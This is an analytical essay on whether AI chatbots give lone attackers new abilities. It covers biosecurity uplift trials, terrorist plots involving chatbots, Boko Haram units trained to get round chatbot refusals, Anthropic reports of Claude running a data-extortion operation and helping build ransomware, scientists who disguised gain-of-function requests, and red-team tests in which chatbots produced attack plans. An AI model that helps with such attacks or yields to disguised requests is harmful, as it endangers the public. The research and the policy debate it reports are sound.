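The average also obscures the most worrying result, which is that one Kimi user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's combined total. It could be a fluke, or that person may have been unusually able. But if the danger comes from the rare person who succeeds, the frequency of such scores matters more than the typical novice's score, and 20 participants are far too few to estimate it.

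### Whether experts matter more

Many biosecurity researchers think that attention should go to trained biologists rather than novices. A trained biologist can spot a chatbot's mistakes, ask better questions and already perform many of the steps, so a little help might be enough. On this view, AI will make some experts dangerous well before it does the same for beginners, and a trial that finds no effect on novices could be falsely reassuring. Sandberg and Nelson's risk-chain model supports the claim that experts will become dangerous first, because powerful actors are more likely to be the attackers as long as the chain has many steps.

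In OpenAI's 2024 trial of planning exercises, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for biologists with PhDs and by 0.25 points for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Later trials by Anthropic found larger effects. The company reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled the performance of PhD-level participants on a virus-reconstruction exercise, compared with the internet alone. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it reported a trial in which PhD-level biologists planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but graders judged no plan fully viable.

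These gains and the null result for Amazon's novices don't establish that experts benefit more than novices, because the trials used different models, tasks and scoring. OpenAI's trial allows a fairer comparison because both groups did similar work with the same model, but it is also the oldest, and the differences it found could be due to chance.

It is reasonable to keep studying novices, because the most skilled people may need AI least. If the Justice Department was right about Bruce Ivins, he carried out the anthrax attacks without AI. Experts are also few, and Bostrom's argument is about the number of capable people growing from thousands to millions, which would require helping people with much less training. Biology graduates and scientists from neighbouring fields fall between the two groups. They are numerous and partly trained, so they seem at least as important to study as complete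 beginners or leading virologists.

As of mid-2026, nobody appeared to have published a wet-lab trial of AI with experts or even moderately experienced biologists. The claim that these groups will be the first to gain dangerous abilities is therefore plausible but untested in the lab, where it matters most. In an essay for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the Active Site trial argues that work on such trials should begin now. Expert teams are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the research is new, and experiments closer to real weapons need stricter oversight.

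### What the trials leave out

None of these experiments involved anyone who wanted to hurt people. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and 84 per cent of them attended nearly every session for eight weeks. Righetti estimates that most real plotters give up within a few months. Chatbots might keep some of them from getting discouraged and giving up, but a trial with paid volunteers can't test this.

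Active Site also provided the laboratory and the materials. Its participants had to pick the right items from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they didn't have to buy anything, build a workspace or hide what they were doing. Their work ended with a sample of harmless virus, so they never had to produce it in quantity or deliver it to a target. They also did the core tasks as separate exercises, and Hong and colleagues warn that success at these doesn't show someone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone. Amazon's participants had to think about supplies, secrecy and delivery, but only in writing.

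These omissions make the trials easier than a real attack, but other differences make them harder. A real attacker could take more than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for advice, all of which Active Site prohibited. He might also be better at using AI than the participants were. In the trial, 40 per cent of the AI users never uploaded a photograph of their work, though the models could have commented on it. Those who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so it's uncertain how much this mattered. The METR essay accepts that such trials could overstate or understate the effect of AI outside the laboratory.

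The most obvious problem is that the models become outdated during a trial. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while participants were still in the laboratory. The essay proposes running a trial about every six months to check what the quicker written tests seem to show. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change if the trial were repeated with newer models. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of AI users would succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

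That may be too cautious, because at least one obstacle seems to have shrunk. In the summer of 2025, wrong DNA sequences had held back AI users. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the novices scored 78 per cent on a computer test of DNA design with AI and 17 per cent without it. In November 2026, Reflection AI ran the same kind of test on 13 open-weight models working alone, and three passed every attempt it scored. The test covers only ten sequences, and a design that passes on a computer may still fail in the lab. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running wet-lab trials for its more capable models.

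## How attackers have used AI so far

People who want to hurt others have been using chatbots for several years, mostly to prepare attacks with guns, knives and home-made bombs. These cases show what attackers ask for, though they lack the controls of a laboratory trial. AI's effect on lone offenders is clearest in computer crime, where one person can attack many targets without a workshop or a laboratory.

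### Violent plots

In October 2026 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, published *Tell me how to make a bomb*, a study of terrorists' use of chatbots. Since the start of 2025, the ICCT had identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI. The study analyses twelve violent plots in which the plotters used chatbots for support. It covers operations but not propaganda, for which many militants already use AI.

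A dozen plots in almost two years is not many. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks and 486 arrests in the European Union in 2025 alone. The real number of AI-assisted plots is probably higher than the known number, since outsiders learn that a plotter used a chatbot only if the police find the conversations and disclose them. Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August 2026 over a suspected school attack and alleged that he had used AI to plan it, but they released few details.

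ICCT chose its cases because AI was involved, so they can't show whether plotters who use chatbots succeed more often than those who don't. Known cases probably also overrepresent failed plots, because police can search the phone of someone they have arrested, while a careful plotter may leave no trace. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes rapid growth, but this is weak evidence that chatbots help attackers, because chatbot use was growing among everyone else too. If 60 per cent of potential attackers used a chatbot for schoolwork and shopping, chatbots would probably turn up in many of their plots even if they helped with none of them.

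One of the best-documented cases is the explosion in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself outside the Trump hotel in a rented Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fireworks and fuel. The truck blew up, and seven people nearby suffered minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the local sheriff called this a game-changer.

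ChatGPT probably saved Livelsberger some time searching, but it's hard to see what else it changed. He had spent nearly two decades in the army, the materials were ordinary consumer goods, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet. Righetti's estimates suggest that most plotters give up, and saving time could matter for one who was about to, but there is no sign that Livelsberger was close to giving up.

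The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had no such training, so AI is more likely to have added to what he could do. He killed himself and injured four other people. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They also said another man had shipped him a large quantity of the chemicals he needed, which is help a chatbot couldn't have provided.

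Indian investigators make a similar claim about a car bombing in Delhi in November 2025. The charge sheet reportedly states that the main accused learned about making a bomb from both YouTube and ChatGPT, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Because the accused reportedly used both, it is difficult to attribute that knowledge to either one.

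Other attackers needed hardly any technical help. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, groups the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings with a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, a knife attack in Tira, Israel, and a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It mainly warns that long conversations with a chatbot might feed a person's grievances and fixations even if no extremist is steering the conversation. In Bostrom's argument, this would raise *p*, the chance that a capable person tries to attack, without changing *N*, the number of capable people.

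If chatbots often make people violent who would otherwise have stayed peaceful, trials of technical skill measure the wrong thing. But a handful of cases can't show that a chatbot had this effect. Byman and Subrahmanian point out that most isolated people never become terrorists and that exposure to extremist material rarely leads to violence.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of attackers using AI comes from north-east Nigeria. In the summer of 2025 and early 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. Her study came out in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that, according to the former members, both main factions had set up special units to question chatbots and pass the answers to commanders.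 They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The chatbots sometimes refused, but trained users found ways round the refusals.

The group had help with this. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives visited the camps of the faction aligned with Islamic State to train selected commanders. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers also provided laptops, and contacts outside Nigeria helped the units manage accounts and paid subscriptions.

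Juelich's interviewees described only conventional uses. These included identifying captured military equipment, repairing weapons, making bombs more powerful and reviewing failed attacks. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen of them died in training and eight made the jump.

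These accounts suggested that terrorists were adopting AI faster than previously thought. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) had tried to explain why adoption was relatively slow. Juelich argues that outsiders underestimated adoption because they mostly studied what they could see online, such as propaganda, and missed what was happening in the camps.

Juelich's study doesn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's abilities, and she doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. The former members were comparing, from memory, the group before and after it started using AI, and other things may also have changed in between. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI reached the camps by the same routes that had long carried weapons skills and battlefield tactics, so the group could have been learning from people as well as from chatbots.

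The interviews show an organization using AI to make itself stronger. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves and had to send their questions up the chain of command. This is close to the opposite of Friedman's individual, who acts without an institution. A lone actor can use the same chatbots, but he has no visiting trainers, no one to replace a blocked account and no squad to test the advice on.

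### Single operators in computer crime

Hacking requires much less of this support. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude to break into organizations, steal their data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports at least 17 victims within a month, including healthcare organizations, emergency services and government bodies. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000, though this doesn't show how much any victim paid.

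Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person could now do what might once have required a team, and that Claude had been "executing the operation end-to-end". But he was talking about "a sophisticated actor", and the operator apparently knew what to ask for and gained mostly in speed and scale. Whether the operator worked alone is also less certain than Klein suggested, since some press accounts described a ring.

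The same Anthropic report contains a better example of AI making up for missing skill. A seller based in Britain used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have built or repaired the ransomware's core parts without AI. That is plausible given the seller's requests, but criminals were already selling ransomware to one another before chatbots existed, so someone who couldn't write it could buy it, as this seller's own customers did.

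Anthropic went further a year later in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, one of its conclusions is that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC7 Chicago, reports the related claim that lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible even a year earlier.

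This is the strongest claim yet that AI is producing superempowered individuals, and Anthropic has an unusually good view of the evidence because it can read what its users asked for. But Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse." States also have advantages besides skill, such as time, spies and protection from arrest, that a chatbot doesn't give a criminal working alone.

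The selection could also make the problem look smaller than it is. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects on its own models. No AI company can see what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generating models on Hugging Face in May 2026, though many of these are presumably small or near-copies of one another. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases in the September report involved Anthropic's newer and more powerful models.

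Lone operators will probably benefit from AI sooner in hacking than in biology, because a failed break-in usually sets the attacker back little and the next target can be tried within minutes, whereas a failed culture can waste weeks. Suppose that each break-in attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. A criminal with time for ten targets has about an 18 per cent chance of getting into at least one, while a criminal with time for 100 has about an 87 per cent chance. An AI that saved labour could therefore make a criminal who usually fails likely to succeed, even if it did not improve any single attempt.

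But stealing data from 17 organizations falls far short of Robb's forecast of a lone attacker declaring war on the world and winning. Extortion also gives the criminal a reason to limit the damage, because a victim who can't recover has less reason to pay. A lone attacker who wanted only to destroy would not have that reason, but none of the single operators described here had that aim.

### Scientists who hid their purpose

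The biological cases in the September report are closer to what AI developers fear most, but the users weren't novices. In May 2026 a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The proposal was for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, in this case affecting how the virus spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The company said such work could certainly help develop vaccines and treatments, but could also make the virus more dangerous.

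The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists in these cases had evaded controls that keep out users from blocked regions and had disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic banned their accounts. It could not establish what they wanted, which is partly why it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

Evading the regional controls is weak evidence of bad intent, because anyone in a blocked country has to do it to use Claude. Disguising the research is more suspicious, though a legitimate virologist tired of refusals might do the same. A grant application suggests a scientist who expects a funder to read the plan, which is not how a lone terrorist would normally work. If a weapons programme was behind any of these requests, it more likely belonged to a state or an institution, the kind of actor that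 Nelson and Hersman complained AI safety work neglects.

The report says more about the models than about their users. According to Anthropic, its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models and has restricted their use for a wide range of biological questions. As with the earlier ASL-3 decision, the company can't rule out the danger, but it has not shown that an expert gained a dangerous ability.

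### Faster work or new abilities

Researchers have also tested chatbots by posing as terrorists. DW reported in July 2026 that the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism got usable answers to about a third of its requests to 27 models. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed the researchers' safety test. According to *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office found in November that four leading chatbots would produce viable attack plans.

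Such results show that safeguards often fail, but they don't measure uplift. The information might be easy to find with a web search, and a plan that looks viable to an investigator still needs someone who can get the materials, keep the secret and go through with it.

Sceptics among terrorism scholars think most of the evidence so far shows AI helping terrorists do familiar things faster, such as researching a target or translating propaganda. They see little sign that it lets terrorists do anything new. They argue that terrorists have historically been quick to adopt new means of communication but have preferred simple, proven weapons. A chatbot has many of the traits on Cronin's list, including being cheap, accessible and easy to use. Those traits make it attractive as a research tool but don't make a pathogen easier to grow.

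The violent cases mostly fit this view, but the hacking cases fit it less well. When labour limits an attacker, greater efficiency can give him a new ability. One person who can do a team's work in a month has gained an ability, even if the team already knew how to do each step.

Byman and Subrahmanian fall between the sceptics and the alarmed. They expect AI to reinforce existing trends, including the shift towards lone actors, and to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent. They don't expect a dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks, because many plots collapse through stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and a chatbot can't remove those problems. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, so even a modest improvement in attackers' skill with those weapons could lead to more deaths.

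They also expect AI to strengthen the states that terrorists are fighting, at some risk to privacy and civil liberties. Chatbots can already help the police by leaving a record of what a suspect asked, as ChatGPT did in Las Vegas, but investigators there read the record after the explosion. To prevent an attack, someone has to notice the conversation in time and decide that it is more than curiosity or fiction. A plotter using an open-weight model may leave nothing for a company to notice.

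Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, including Juelich, take the possibility of a much larger attack more seriously in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026). They examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and end with nine predictions about how the first major one may happen. The predictions are useful because later events can prove them wrong, but they aren't evidence that such an attack is coming. If none occurs, predictions about its form will remain untested.

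The disagreement affects where governments and companies put their effort. The sceptics worry that imagined AI catastrophes will draw money and attention away from ordinary counterterrorism, and like Bergen they cite the Iraq war as a warning. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) instead urges AI companies to give conventional attacks similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The known violent cases support that advice, since the attackers who used chatbots overwhelmingly chose conventional weapons. But it's unclear from these cases how much protection the change would bring, because someone refused by a chatbot can still use a search engine.
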